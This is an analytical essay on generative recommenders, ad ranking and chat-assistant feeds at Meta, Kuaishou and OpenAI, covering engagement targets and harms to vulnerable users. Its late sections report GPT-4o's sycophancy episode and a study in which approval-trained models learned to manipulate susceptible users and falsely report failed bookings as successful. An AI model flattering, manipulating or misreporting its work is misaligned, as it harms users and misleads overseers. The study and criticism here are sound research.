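Meta's models used to learn about ads largely through labels for the advertiser, campaign, ad and product. These labels change constantly, and the models have learned nothing about a new one. GenRecs uses language models to describe an ad's text and images with a shared set of semantic tokens for attributes such as brand, colour and style. Like semantic IDs, these tokens link a new ad to similar ones. Matt Steiner, a Meta vice-president responsible for ad ranking, told AdExchanger that this shortens but does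 not eliminate the learning period for a new ad.

GenRecs also includes a generative retrieval model, which Steiner compared to a small language model. It takes in the posts and ads a person has engaged with and predicts which ads will be relevant to her. Meta adds these ads to the candidates from Andromeda, its existing retrieval system, and the ranking models choose among all of them. Like Spotify's GLIDE, the model supplements the existing cascade.

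Meta reported the gains of 8.3% in clicks and 15.7% in conversions on Facebook in its announcement of GenRecs, but they are for its ranking improvements combined, so they don't show how much GenRecs contributed.

Advertisers can restrict who sees an ad, which creates a problem for generative ad retrieval that OneRec does not face. In *GRACE*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that even when their model generated only codes that belonged to real ads, just 23.55% of the resulting ads could be shown to the user. Checking the targeting rules during generation, and dropping any branch of the search that led to no eligible ad, raised the share to 40.42%. Most of the ads were still ineligible, probably because ads with similar content, and therefore similar codes, can have different targeting rules.

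Meta expects such rules to matter less. Steiner told AdExchanger that targeting is becoming less important as the models get better at finding the right audience. In Marketing Brew's *How Meta’s AI push is changing ad creation* (2026), the head of one marketing agency says Meta encourages advertisers to keep audiences broad and gives them fewer ways to restrict targeting.

This hides the decision about which users see an ad. If a betting company had to select "people interested in gambling" from a menu, a regulator could see the choice and forbid it. When the company asks only for as many sign-ups as possible, GEM may lead the ranking models to show the ad to someone who is trying to quit gambling, although nobody at the company or at Meta chose to target that person.

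Meta has also widened its search. AdExchanger reports that the company now scores every eligible ad for every impression, more than a billion ads a second in total. Each ad gets at least an initial score for the particular user, and only a shortlist reaches the most capable ranking models. The breadth of the search and the accuracy of the predictions, two components of optimization pressure, have both increased.

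### Other ways to share a model of the user

A company can share what it knows about a user across its models without one central model. Another Meta paper, *Mosaic* (2026), describes a set of specialist models that each produce an embedding of the user. The embeddings share one format, so different ranking models can use them in the same way. The specialists stay separate, and engineers choose how often to update each one based on how quickly its output goes out of date. Some run when a request arrives, while the largest run in advance for all users and store the results. Because a user's embedding changes slowly, Meta can also reuse a recent one for up to two hours. Together with other optimizations, this reduced GPU computation by 79%.

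*Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) describes a system for placing ads on websites run by many companies. A central service turns a visitor's recent activity into an embedding and passes it to a separate model, which predicts whether she will click. The service keeps at most 16 events per visitor and deletes them after seven days. If a visitor has opted out, it uses only the current page request.

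| System | What the products share | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | A central model, its predictions and the stored vectors | Hundreds of ranking models |
| Mosaic | A common format for user embeddings | The specialists and the ranking models |
| Open-web model | One embedding for each visitor | The click model |

The open-web system is encouraging for users who want control, because all information about a visitor's past enters through one service and an opt-out has to work only there. The system also uses only a short history, which shows that a shared model doesn't need years of data, although GEM's longer record probably makes its predictions more accurate.

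### What follows a user between products

GEM makes it harder for a person to use different products for different purposes. A man trying to quit gambling might unfollow every betting account on Facebook, then look at betting posts on Instagram during a bad evening. A model limited to Facebook data would learn only from the unfollowing. GEM also learns from his Instagram activity, and can raise the predicted value of a betting ad on Facebook the next morning. Since December 2025, conversations with Meta's AI assistant have also influenced the ads people see.

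Sharing across products lets the system personalize ads for newcomers sooner. Someone who joins Instagram after ten years on Facebook can get personalized ads from the start. Someone new to all of Meta's products benefits less, because LoopFM has no stored vectors for her.

### Whether errors spread, and whether one model is easier to correct

An error in a central model can reach every model that learns from it. A simplified version of distillation shows how much might get through. Suppose a student makes a single prediction, p, and both parts of its loss are log losses. If the true chance of a click is q and GEM predicts t, the average loss is smallest at

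p = (q + λt) / (1 + λ)

If the true chance of a click is 2%, GEM predicts 4% and λ is 1, the student settles on 3%. The student inherits half of GEM's error, and training on real clicks corrects the other half. Meta's students should inherit less, because they have a separate output for learning from the teacher and the Student Adapter corrects some of the teacher's errors beforehand.

Meta acknowledges that outdated or poorly matched predictions from GEM can make the students less accurate. The LoopFM paper shows mathematically that replacing a teacher with a better one can make a student worse if the new teacher loses too much information in compression. Both are evidence that harm can spread in principle, but neither describes an error that spread through Meta's products.

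Real outcomes can correct a wrong prediction but not a badly chosen objective. If the man signs up for a betting site and regrets it, his sign-up still counts as the conversion GEM predicted.

The argument for a central model is that it can be audited and corrected in one place. An auditor could test whether GEM's vectors reveal that someone has a gambling problem, and engineers could retrain GEM to remove that information. If every surface and objective had a separate system, they would have to repeat this work for each one and would probably miss some.

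However, hundreds of students would still have to learn the correction. LoopFM adds more delay because it stores past vectors. With a 30-day window, a student could still be receiving vectors from the faulty version almost a month after engineers fixed GEM, unless Meta deleted or recalculated them. Replacing them gradually can also make predictions worse. In the Taobao experiment, updating the teacher for each new day of data lowered AUC from 0.6344 to 0.6311, apparently because vectors from different versions were incompatible.

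Outsiders currently gain little from having one model to examine. Rijo notes that no independent auditor has checked Meta's performance figures, and these are much easier to verify than what the vectors reveal about people. To test the claim that a central model is easier to correct, Meta could remove one type of information from GEM and measure how long that information continues to influence each product.

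European law already limits the data such a model may combine. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to get a user's consent before combining personal data across their main services. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and letting Meta combine their data for personalized ads. The decision concerned the choice Meta offered in 2024, before it launched GEM, and did not address any particular model. If a user refuses consent, removing Instagram activity from a Facebook ranking model's inputs might not be enough, because the vectors from GEM could carry the same information.

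## Advertising models that optimize revenue and generate the video

Meta's GEM predicts how people will respond to ads that other models have retrieved. Kuaishou's GR4AD generates an ad's code token by token, as OneRec does for videos. Its reward is the ad's eCPM, the revenue Kuaishou expects from showing the ad a thousand times. Xue and colleagues deployed GR4AD to more than 400 million users.

That revenue depends on both what advertisers pay and what users do. In an invented example, one advertiser pays 2 yuan per click and 3% of viewers click, so a thousand showings earn 60 yuan. Another pays 200 yuan per sale and one viewer in 2,000 buys, so a thousand showings earn 100 yuan. The second ad earns more even though people respond to it 60 times less often, so a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean a more relevant ad.

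### Training on what an ad earns

GR4AD's supervised training differs from OneRec's in two ways. After generating an ad's code, the model predicts one more token, which stands for a band of eCPM, and Kuaishou can use this prediction to reorder the ads. The engineers also multiply each training example by a weight:

weight = user's long-term advertising value × depth of the response

Training gives more weight to purchases than to clicks, and more weight to users who earn Kuaishou more money. The model therefore learns most from the people who are worth most to advertisers. Many of them are probably keen shoppers, but some may have trouble resisting ads, and the weighting does not distinguish between them.

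Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards ads with higher eCPM. A reward model estimates the eCPM of each ad in a list. RSPO (Ranking-Guided Softmax Preference Optimization) trains on the order of the whole list, whereas DPO would use one better and one worse ad. For ad i, the published loss simplifies to

loss = log₂( 1 + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ × exp(sⱼ − sᵢ) )

The sum covers every ad j with a lower eCPM than i, and s is β log [π / π_ref], as in DPO. If every weight Mᵢⱼ were 1, this would be the S-DPO loss described earlier, apart from the base of the logarithm. For two ads a given distance apart in the list, Mᵢⱼ grows with the difference in their value, so the mistakes that cost Kuaishou more money count more in training.

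RSPO drops the reference policy when there is no reliable record of it or when the current model has moved too far from it. Xue and colleagues explain that an outdated reference can make training unstable. However, this removes the restraint in the cases where the policy has drifted most, so supervised training has to limit further drift instead. The weight on supervised training rises when the model's ranking of the ads differs from their ranking by value.

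Live tests show how much each change added to revenue over Kuaishou's older advertising system:

| Version | Revenue |
|---|---|
| OneRec-V2 | +1.68% |
| With codes designed for ads | +1.92% |
| With value-aware supervised training | +2.80% |
| With RSPO | +3.86% |
| With automatic balancing of the two kinds of training | +4.01% |
| Final system, with more efficient search and decoding | +4.28% |

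Training on commercial value added 2.09 percentage points, more than Kuaishou gained by replacing the older system with OneRec-V2. The total would have been 3.16% with DPO or 3.21% with GRPO in place of RSPO.

### How GR4AD-X finds valuable ads

Even after this training, the model's probabilities were a poor guide to which ads were valuable. *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xiao, Sheng et al., 2026) examined the ads that reached Kuaishou's final ranking stage. The ten ads with the highest eCPM and the ten to which the model gave the highest probability overlapped by only about 2%. If about 500 ads reached that stage, a random order would produce the same overlap.

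The engineers blame rewards that apply only to complete codes. If the first two tokens lead to valuable ads but the third is a poor choice, the low reward counts against all three. Their new system, GR4AD-X, also assigns each partial code a value, the average eCPM of the sampled ads whose codes begin with it. A small output network at each level learns to predict these values.

The predictions also guide the search. In an invented example, the search keeps two partial codes at each step, and the woman who repairs bicycles has opened the app. The most probable first tokens lead to cycling ads (50%) and kitchen ads (35%). Their four most probable continuations are:

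| First two tokens | Probability (rank) | Predicted eCPM (rank) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling → repair tools | 25% (1) | 15 yuan (2) | 0.83 |
| Kitchen → pans | 20% (2) | 12 yuan (3) | 0.58 |
| Cycling → electric bicycles | 15% (3) | 60 yuan (1) | 0.75 |
| Kitchen → knives | 8% (4) | 8 yuan (4) | 0.40 |

Ordinary beam search keeps repair tools and pans. One of the electric bicycle ads would earn 90 yuan per thousand showings, but the search has dropped it before choosing a third token. GR4AD-X first takes twice as many partial codes as it will keep, then scores each of them:

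score = 1 / (κ + rank by probability) + 1 / (κ + rank by value)

With κ set to 1, the search keeps repair tools and electric bicycles and can reach the 90-yuan ad. It drops pans, although the model gave them a higher probability of matching this user.

GR4AD-X doesn't use predicted value to choose the first token, because doing so led the search to codes with few valid ads. It also can't recover a partial code that is too improbable to enter the wider pool. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes the same limit in another deployed system that considers business value during its search.

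GR4AD-X raised revenue by 3.07% over GR4AD. Pruning by value contributed 0.21 percentage points of this, and rewards for partial codes contributed 0.28. A final step, in which the same network compares complete ads using more information about each one, contributed 0.58. As with OneRec, selecting from finished candidates helped more than changing what the model generated. Giving each ad several codes, which helps when an ad lies near the boundary between two clusters, contributed another 0.58 points. Most of the rest came from efficient ways of enlarging the model.

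After the changes, the overlap between the ten most valuable ads and the model's top ten rose from 2% to 30%. Part of that rise was inevitable because the new score includes predicted value. But the overlap also rose from 1.7% to 14.5% when the engineers ranked ads using only the probability of the first token, so the training had shifted the model's own probabilities towards ads that pay more.

### Making a video to fit a predicted interest

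GR4AD still has to choose among ads that somebody has made. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, describe a Kuaishou system that can produce a new one in three stages:

1. A recommender similar to GR4AD predicts a semantic ID for what the user would like to see. One part of the ID describes the subject, and the other describes style, rhythm and atmosphere. This takes about 100 milliseconds.
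2. A language model with 8 billion parameters turns the ID into a shot-by-shot script, adding product details if the video is an ad. It learned to do this from scripts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for existing videos.
3. Three agents make the video with the help of video generators and other tools. One plans the pictures, another adds speech and music, and the third adds subtitles, effects and a call to action. All three are the same language model with different prompts. This stage takes about three minutes.

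Generating a video takes three minutes, which is too long for a user to wait for an ad, so Kuaishou makes the videos outside the request and stores them by ID. If a stored video has the right subject but the wrong style, the system shows it and schedules the missing version. If no stored video has the right subject, the system shows the nearest match and adds the user's predicted ID to the generation queue. Each video is therefore personalized to a predicted interest, which many users may share.

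Reinforcement learning uses three kinds of reward:

- **User feedback** includes real clicks, likes, saves and purchases. Because these are rare and arrive late, the engineers add predictions from existing ranking models.
- **Quality** covers the pictures, the match between sound and picture, and the effects.
- **Interest alignment** measures how closely the script and the finished video match the predicted ID.

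For the video agents, the engineers combine them as follows:

reward = feedback − λ₁ × max(0, τ₁ − quality) − λ₂ × max(0, τ₂ − alignment)

The thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ are minimum standards, and training adjusts the penalties λ₁ and λ₂ according to how far the videos fall short. Once a video meets both standards, only more clicks, purchases or other feedback can raise its reward. Unlike OneRec's reinforcement learning, this training keeps a KL penalty.

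Training with the alignment reward raised an "interest alignment score" from 0.707 to 0.828. Three AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic produced the score by rating how faithfully 1,000 videos followed their scripts. The name is misleading because the score doesn't measure whether the videos interested or benefited users.

Cheng and colleagues also asked 20 people to compare the agents' videos with those from a fixed production process. They preferred the agents' videos in 52.9% of comparisons and the fixed process's videos in 34.4%. AI judges chose the agents' videos more often, by 70.1% to 28.7%. The human judges included engineers, product managers and advertising clients, so their preferences may differ from those of ordinary viewers.

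In a live test, the full system raised advertising revenue by 1.87% over Kuaishou's existing generative recommender. The new two-part IDs, which improved the choice among existing ads, accounted for 0.90%. Adding the generated videos and their training raised revenue by about another 0.96%. Cheng and colleagues nonetheless attribute the 1.87% gain to personalized video generation.

### When the catalogue no longer limits the system

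The new system can generate a video from a semantic ID that matches no existing video, whereas such an ID is an error in OneRec.

Training a video generator on clicks and purchases can make even its average video score higher than before, which a wider search cannot do because it leaves the available videos unchanged. People who make videos also learn from what gets clicks, but more slowly, and they may refuse to make something they find distasteful.

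Reward hacking may become easier too. A recommender that chooses among uploaded videos can exploit a reward model's errors only if someone has uploaded a video that the model overrates, whereas a generator can learn to make one. Real feedback and the KL penalty should limit this, but neither protects a user whose clicks are a poor guide to what is good for him. For the man trying to quit gambling, the system could learn which subject and tone of voice are best at drawing him back.

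The evidence so far suggests that tailoring ads has a modest effect. Kuaishou's revenue gain of about 1% is consistent with the small benefit in most of the persuasion experiments described earlier. But Kuaishou tested an early system that reuses stored videos, and faster generation would allow much closer tailoring.

### Vibes and Sora

Meta and OpenAI have both built feeds in which every video is AI-generated, although people write the prompts and decide what to post. Meta launched Vibes inside its Meta AI app in September 2025. According to Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025), the feed is meant to help people find creative inspiration and try the company's video tools. Meta also said at the launch that the feed becomes more personalized over time. Inspiration is not a measurable target, so this description doesn't establish what the ranking model optimizes.

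OpenAI was more specific when it launched its Sora app the same month, writing in *Sora 2 is here*, "We are not optimizing for time spent in feed". By default, the feed favoured people the user knew and videos likely to inspire her own. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists likes, comments, views and remixes among the signals the feed might use. Making videos is probably a healthier target than watching them, but it is still a proxy, since someone can remix videos late into the night and regret it.

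Sora users could tell the recommender in ordinary language what they wanted to see, and they could stop it from using their ChatGPT history. Parents could turn off personalization and limit continuous scrolling for teenagers. OpenAI said it would ask users about their wellbeing from time to time. Chris Messina, writing on the app-discovery site Product Hunt, quoted a stronger launch promise that OpenAI would close Sora if most users didn't feel after six months that it had improved their lives and OpenAI couldn't fix the problem.

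Meta's documented controls for Vibes mainly concern people's likenesses. Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* explains that users can choose who may put them in a video, receive a notice when someone does, and delete the result.

OpenAI announced Sora's closure in March 2026 and withdrew the product on 26 April, before its promise could be fairly tested. iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* reports that monthly downloads had fallen from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, and that the company gave no reason for the closure at the time. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes it to the amount of computation Sora used. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he became "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive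 Sora* has since reported that the company may bring Sora back. Outsiders can't tell whether the feed's design worked unless OpenAI publishes the results of its wellbeing questions.

In February 2026, Meta began testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico, citing strong early use. *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Meta gave no usage figures and planned to sell subscriptions for extra video generation. By mid-2026, Meta's help pages described Vibes as a separate app and website that was not available everywhere.

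### Relevance, cheap production and "slop"

The platforms argue that people will see content that suits them better. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the company's apps would understand each person's goals and could generate content for them, Infobae reported. Cheng and colleagues similarly argue that generated content could serve unusual interests, which a fixed catalogue may not cover.

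Small sellers may also benefit. With GR4AD, Kuaishou delivered 17.5% more advertising for small and medium-sized advertisers, and conversion rates rose by 10.17%. Xue and colleagues credit content-based codes, which generalize better, and an index that can include a new ad within seconds. They say the platform, advertisers and users all benefit, although their evidence that users do is the conversion rate. Automatic production could help a small shop that can't afford to film an ad, but Cheng and colleagues measured the platform's revenue, not such shops' costs or sales.

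Critics doubt that people need more AI-generated video. Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App* argues that most ideas for videos are poor, and that AI lets people publish so many that everyone else has to sift through them. It also objects that an all-AI feed works against the human connection that social media should provide. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, asks whether the format can work "when nearly everyone involved is a bot". The Associated Press's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports concern among academics and advocacy groups about nonconsensual images and realistic deepfakes.

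Better models and stricter filters could address some of these complaints, but they would not address OpenAI's criticism of other companies when it launched Sora, that their ways of making money reward decisions that conflict with users' wellbeing. Kuaishou's system builds such an incentive into video generation because its main reward is clicks and purchases. That incentive may also help the system stay in operation. Sora earned an estimated $2.1 million from in-app purchases over its lifetime, while a generator trained on responses to ads can pay for itself if the extra advertising revenue covers its computing costs.

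## Chat assistants with feeds: ChatGPT Pulse and Meta AI

The recommenders described so far infer what people want from what they watch, click and buy. A chat assistant can also use what people tell it. In late 2025, OpenAI and Meta began using conversations to choose material that people had not asked for. OpenAI showed this material in Pulse, a daily set of cards inside ChatGPT, while Meta used the conversations to adjust the feeds and ads in its existing apps.

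### A feed that ended each morning

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) announced Pulse on 25 September for people on the Pro plan. Each night, ChatGPT went through a user's past chats, saved memories and feedback, and researched a few topics that seemed relevant. The next morning, it presented the results as illustrated cards. Someone training for a triathlon might get suggested next steps. Users could also connect Gmail and Google Calendar, which were off by default, and might then get a draft meeting agenda or a reminder to buy a birthday present.

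OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* lists the signals Pulse used to choose topics: memories, reactions to earlier cards, direct requests, connected apps, and news related to what the user had already explored. OpenAI wanted Pulse to balance familiar subjects with new ones. The page does not explain how Pulse weighed these signals or whether OpenAI trained it to optimize a particular metric.

Users could steer Pulse in ordinary language. A request made before 10 p.m., such as one for free local events that would go ahead in the rain, usually affected the next morning's cards. Users could also rate cards with a thumbs up or down, and read or delete their past feedback. Students who tested Pulse before its launch told OpenAI that it became useful once they started saying what they wanted to see.

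OpenAI described Pulse as "Meant to work for you, not to keep you scrolling", and parts of the design support this. The cards ended with a message that there were no more that day, and each one disappeared after a day unless the user saved or asked about it. At launch, Platformer's *ChatGPT develops a Pulse* was more sceptical and called it "a new feed to scroll".

A short feed limits how long someone can scroll, but it is no less selective. Pulse wrote its cards for each user, so it could cover any subject ChatGPT could research, but it showed only a handful. Whether that selection was good for the user depended on its purpose.

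### From Pulse to scheduled tasks and dots

OpenAI announced on 17 June 2026 that it was ending Pulse and gave Pro users another 14 days of access, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI had planned to extend Pulse to the cheaper Plus plan and eventually to everyone, but it was still a preview for Pro users when it closed.

OpenAI said proactive features had proved most useful when they were personal, led to action and let the user steer. It also cited "strong engagement" with tasks inside Pulse as a sign that people valued having a place for tasks. Engagement is a proxy for usefulness, as it is in a video feed, though people who keep using a reminder probably find it useful.

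Scheduled tasks replaced Pulse. A user can ask for a daily briefing based on her chats and emails, or have ChatGPT watch for something and notify her only when there is news. This gives some of the initiative back to the user, because she gets a briefing only if she asks for one. Tasks that nobody looks at may pause automatically. Since August 2026, people on the free plan have been able to run up to three tasks, each at most once a day.

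OpenAI launched dots, agents that work continuously on a user's goals between conversations, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot noticing an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, or finding that a recently bought television has become cheaper and preparing a refund request. Dots are now available worldwide on the Plus, Pro and Business plans. In late October, OpenAI also began letting dots send some American users unprompted texts with updates that might be relevant.

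ChatGPT also has small, conventional recommenders. Since August, some paying users have seen suggestions on the home page based on their conversations and connected tools. ChatGPT also recommends plugins, ranking them by whether people keep using them after installation. This is a better target than the number of installations because plugins that disappoint people rank lower.

### Where advertising comes in

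Pulse probably never carried ads. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads are limited to the Free and Go plans, and Pulse was available only on Pro. Dots are also limited to plans without ads. Free users can now have scheduled tasks, however, and ads may appear below ChatGPT's responses. The help page doesn't mention scheduled tasks, so it's unclear whether an ad could appear below a free user's morning briefing.

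OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It chooses ads by expected relevance and outcomes, and also considers advertisers' bids in the ranking. If personalization is on, past chats and memories can influence which ads appear. Advertisers don't receive the conversations. Users can turn off personalization, or give up some features to use the free plan without ads. Ads can't appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics.

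OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads will not influence answers, and states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The promise covers the assistant, but the ad system has separate targets. According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, they can pay for views or clicks, or choose conversions as their goal. More responses create more places for ads, so OpenAI has a financial reason to want longer conversations even if nobody trains the assistant to prolong them.

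### Meta AI's conversations and Meta's feeds

Meta keeps its assistant and feeds separate but lets information pass between them. In October 2025 it told users that it would use their conversations with Meta AI to help choose the posts, videos and ads they saw. Sakshi Post's *Should You Trust Meta AI?* reports that this applied to written and spoken chats from 16 December. Someone who asked the assistant for help planning a family holiday, for example, might see ads from travel agencies on Instagram. Reporter.gr's Greek article *Η Meta θα χρησιμοποιεί τις συνομιλίες των χρηστών με το chatbot της*, which draws on Bloomberg, quotes Meta privacy manager Christy Harris confirming that users could not opt out. Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users at the time.

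The change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Elsewhere, Meta said it would not target ads using conversations about several sensitive subjects, including health, political views, sexual orientation, ethnic origin and trade union membership. The News International's *Meta AI ads policy raises privacy concerns across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp* (2026) gives health ads after a health question as an example of the new policy, which contradicts the exclusion Sakshi Post describes but may be a poorly chosen example. The same article reports that more than 36 consumer groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate, arguing that people could not make an informed choice about the use of their conversations.

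Excluding subjects works only if Meta classifies a conversation correctly. If the man who is trying to stop gambling asks Meta AI how to get through a weekend of football without betting, a classifier could reasonably label the conversation as health, in which case Meta should not use it for ads. The classifier could also label it as an interest in football and betting.

Other businesses already sent Meta data about what people did on their websites, which Meta used to choose ads. In June 2026, Meta announced that this data would also influence feeds and Meta AI's answers, according to Social Media Today's *Meta will use off-site activity to customize feed and AI responses*. Someone who bought a tent from an online shop might see more camping videos, and Meta AI could consider the purchase when she asked about holidays. What she then told the assistant could affect her feed and ads.

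Android Authority's *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* reports that the change would start in July in the United States and several other countries. People can stop Meta from using the data to personalize what they see, but businesses can still send it and Meta can still use it to improve its services. Meta also removed a setting that let users disconnect this data from their accounts.

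### What a conversation adds to a click log

The social network X ranks posts in its For You feed with a model derived from Grok, but the ranking code it published in January 2026 doesn't use people's conversations with the chatbot. The model uses a record of the posts a user has liked, replied to or shared to predict how likely they are to respond to a new post in each of more than a dozen ways. The system then combines these predictions in a weighted sum like the one for Instagram Explore, with negative weights for responses such as blocking or reporting. X didn't publish the weights.

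A click log of this kind may not reveal whether a man who watches videos about quitting gambling wants to quit. Suppose 30% of people with his viewing history do. If 20% of those would mention it to an assistant, and only 1% of the others would say anything similar, then the probability that he wants to quit after he has said so is

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.01) ≈ 0.90

One sentence has raised it from 30% to 90% (the numbers are invented). Settling the question from a log might take months of clicks, and might never be possible.

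People also tell assistants about their plans. The woman who repairs bicycles may say that she is leaving in May for a two-week ride and is worried that her knee won't last. A video platform might infer the trip once she started watching clips about panniers, but it would be unlikely to learn the date or the worry. She may also tell the assistant when she has completed a goal, such as buying a bicycle. A shop that sees only her clicks can keep recommending bicycles after she has bought one elsewhere.

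All of this improves prediction, one component of optimization pressure, but doesn't by itself improve the target. Knowing that a man is trying to quit gambling and struggles during football matches would help an assistant suggest other plans for Saturday afternoon, but it would be just as useful for timing a betting ad.

### When the system speaks first

A proactive system can choose both when to contact a user and what to tell her. A person who opens a feed chooses the time herself, and someone who asks an assistant a question also chooses the subject. In the simple model of selection used earlier, picking the best of 16 waking hours instead of a random one gains about 1.8 × ρ × σ from timing alone. The user may also see the message while she is working, eating dinner or trying to stay off her phone.

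No company with a chat assistant has published the reward behind a proactive feature, but Kuaishou has published one for its notifications. *HGenPush* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative recommender that picks videos to send to people's phones. It takes in what a user has watched in the app, which notifications she has received and which she has tapped. It then generates semantic IDs in two ways, one aimed at videos she might like and the other at authors she is likely to keep following.

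Training only on taps had led the model towards clickbait, because a tap shows that a notification attracted someone but not that the video was any good. The engineers therefore added a reward based on what users did after tapping. Each video that a user watches in the session that follows collects points:

| Response to the video | Points |
|---|---|
| Valid play, visit to the author's profile, or time spent in the comments | +2 |
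| Like, follow, share or comment | +1 |
| Short play | −2 |
| Dislike | −5 |
| Report | −10 |

Each video's score is the sum of its points. Suppose a user watches one video properly and likes it, which scores 3, then watches a second properly without responding, which scores 2. She leaves a third almost at once, for −2, and leaves a fourth just as quickly and marks it as disliked, for −7. As in GRPO, the engineers subtract the session's average score, here −1, and divide by the standard deviation, about 3.9. The resulting advantages are 1.02, 0.76, −0.25 and −1.52, so training makes the first two videos more probable and the other two less probable.

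This reward is stricter than the one in OneRec-V2, which gave a video swiped away immediately the same advantage as one watched for an ordinary time. A single report also cancels out five valid plays. But every session begins with a tap on the notification, so the reward excludes people who ignored it, were annoyed by it or turned notifications off. It also doesn't measure whether the people who tapped wanted the notification, since a user might enjoy all four videos and still prefer not to have been notified.

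Liang and colleagues tested three versions against Kuaishou's existing notification system:

| Version | Daily active users | Click-through rate | Time in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos only | +0.126% | +0.998% | +0.095% |
| With the reward for later viewing | +0.153% | +1.075% | +0.145% |
| With authors as well | +0.181% | +1.577% | +0.148% |

The reward accounted for about a third of the final gain in time. It also raised the video forwarding rate by 7.57% and the completion rate by 0.90%, which suggests that it reduced clickbait. Adding authors brought many more taps but almost no extra time, so some of the additional notifications people opened led to little viewing.

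Kuaishou's system serves more than 400 million users, so a 0.181% gain would mean roughly 700,000 more people opening the app each day. Getting people to open the app is close to the purpose of a notification system. By contrast, OpenAI said Pulse was meant to let people get back to their lives, but it published no measurements of whether they did.

### What happens when assistants train on approval

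Besides engagement, a chat assistant can learn from whether users say they like its answers. OpenAI discovered the weakness of that signal in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

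In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It also found that memory sometimes made the problem worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

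The A/B test failed because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. People who enjoy agreement will rate an agreeable model highly in both training and the test.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied this danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models, including Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with reinforcement learning that rewarded approval from simulated users. The simulations covered therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky decisions and political questions. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users. For example, a booking assistant could claim that a reservation had succeeded when it had failed.

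In another experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to recognize them from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. A calculation with invented numbers shows why training would favour this. Suppose honest answers earn an approval of 0.60 from everybody, while manipulative ones earn 0.90 from susceptible users and 0.20 from the rest:

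- Honesty with everyone earns 0.60.
- Manipulating everyone earns 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.20, or about 0.21.
- Manipulating only the 2% earns 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.60, or about 0.61.

Targeting is ahead by less than 0.01. An A/B test would show a slight improvement in approval, and a reviewer reading 50 random conversations would expect to find one that was bad.

Adding ordinary safety training and using other language models to filter out harmful examples both helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation. The main limitation is that the users were simulated, and some were designed to be susceptible to manipulation. The study shows that training on approval can lead a model to target susceptible users when it has clues about who they are, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in products. A system with long-term memory has more clues than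 the models in the experiment, which had to judge each user from a single conversation.

Later experiments with real people support the assumption that they reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. It also reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that optimized for ratings or return visits would therefore tend to select answers that make people less willing to reconcile.

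### Serving a goal that someone has stated

There is still a good case for using conversations. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, Fidji Simo compares proactive assistants to the human assistants wealthy people have always had, who know their employers' preferences and anticipate their needs. Simo was running OpenAI's applications business when it launched Pulse, so she had a product to promote, but the comparison is reasonable. A good human assistant who knew her employer was trying to give up gambling would not remind him of Saturday's odds, even if he had often looked them up.

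A stated goal can also be a better target than engagement. In the earlier model, selection that raised engagement harmed this man because his engagement and his considered judgement were negatively correlated. If he asks an assistant to help him get through a month without betting, the assistant could aim for that. Each evening he spent without betting would count as a success, even if he never opened the app.

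But the goals people state can go out of date. Someone who mentions a triathlon in January may not want a training tip every morning in June, and OpenAI conceded that Pulse might offer advice about projects users had already finished. People also tend to state goals that sound admirable, even if they don't always mean them. An assistant that held users to every stated goal would soon become tiresome, so it also has to give some weight to their behaviour.

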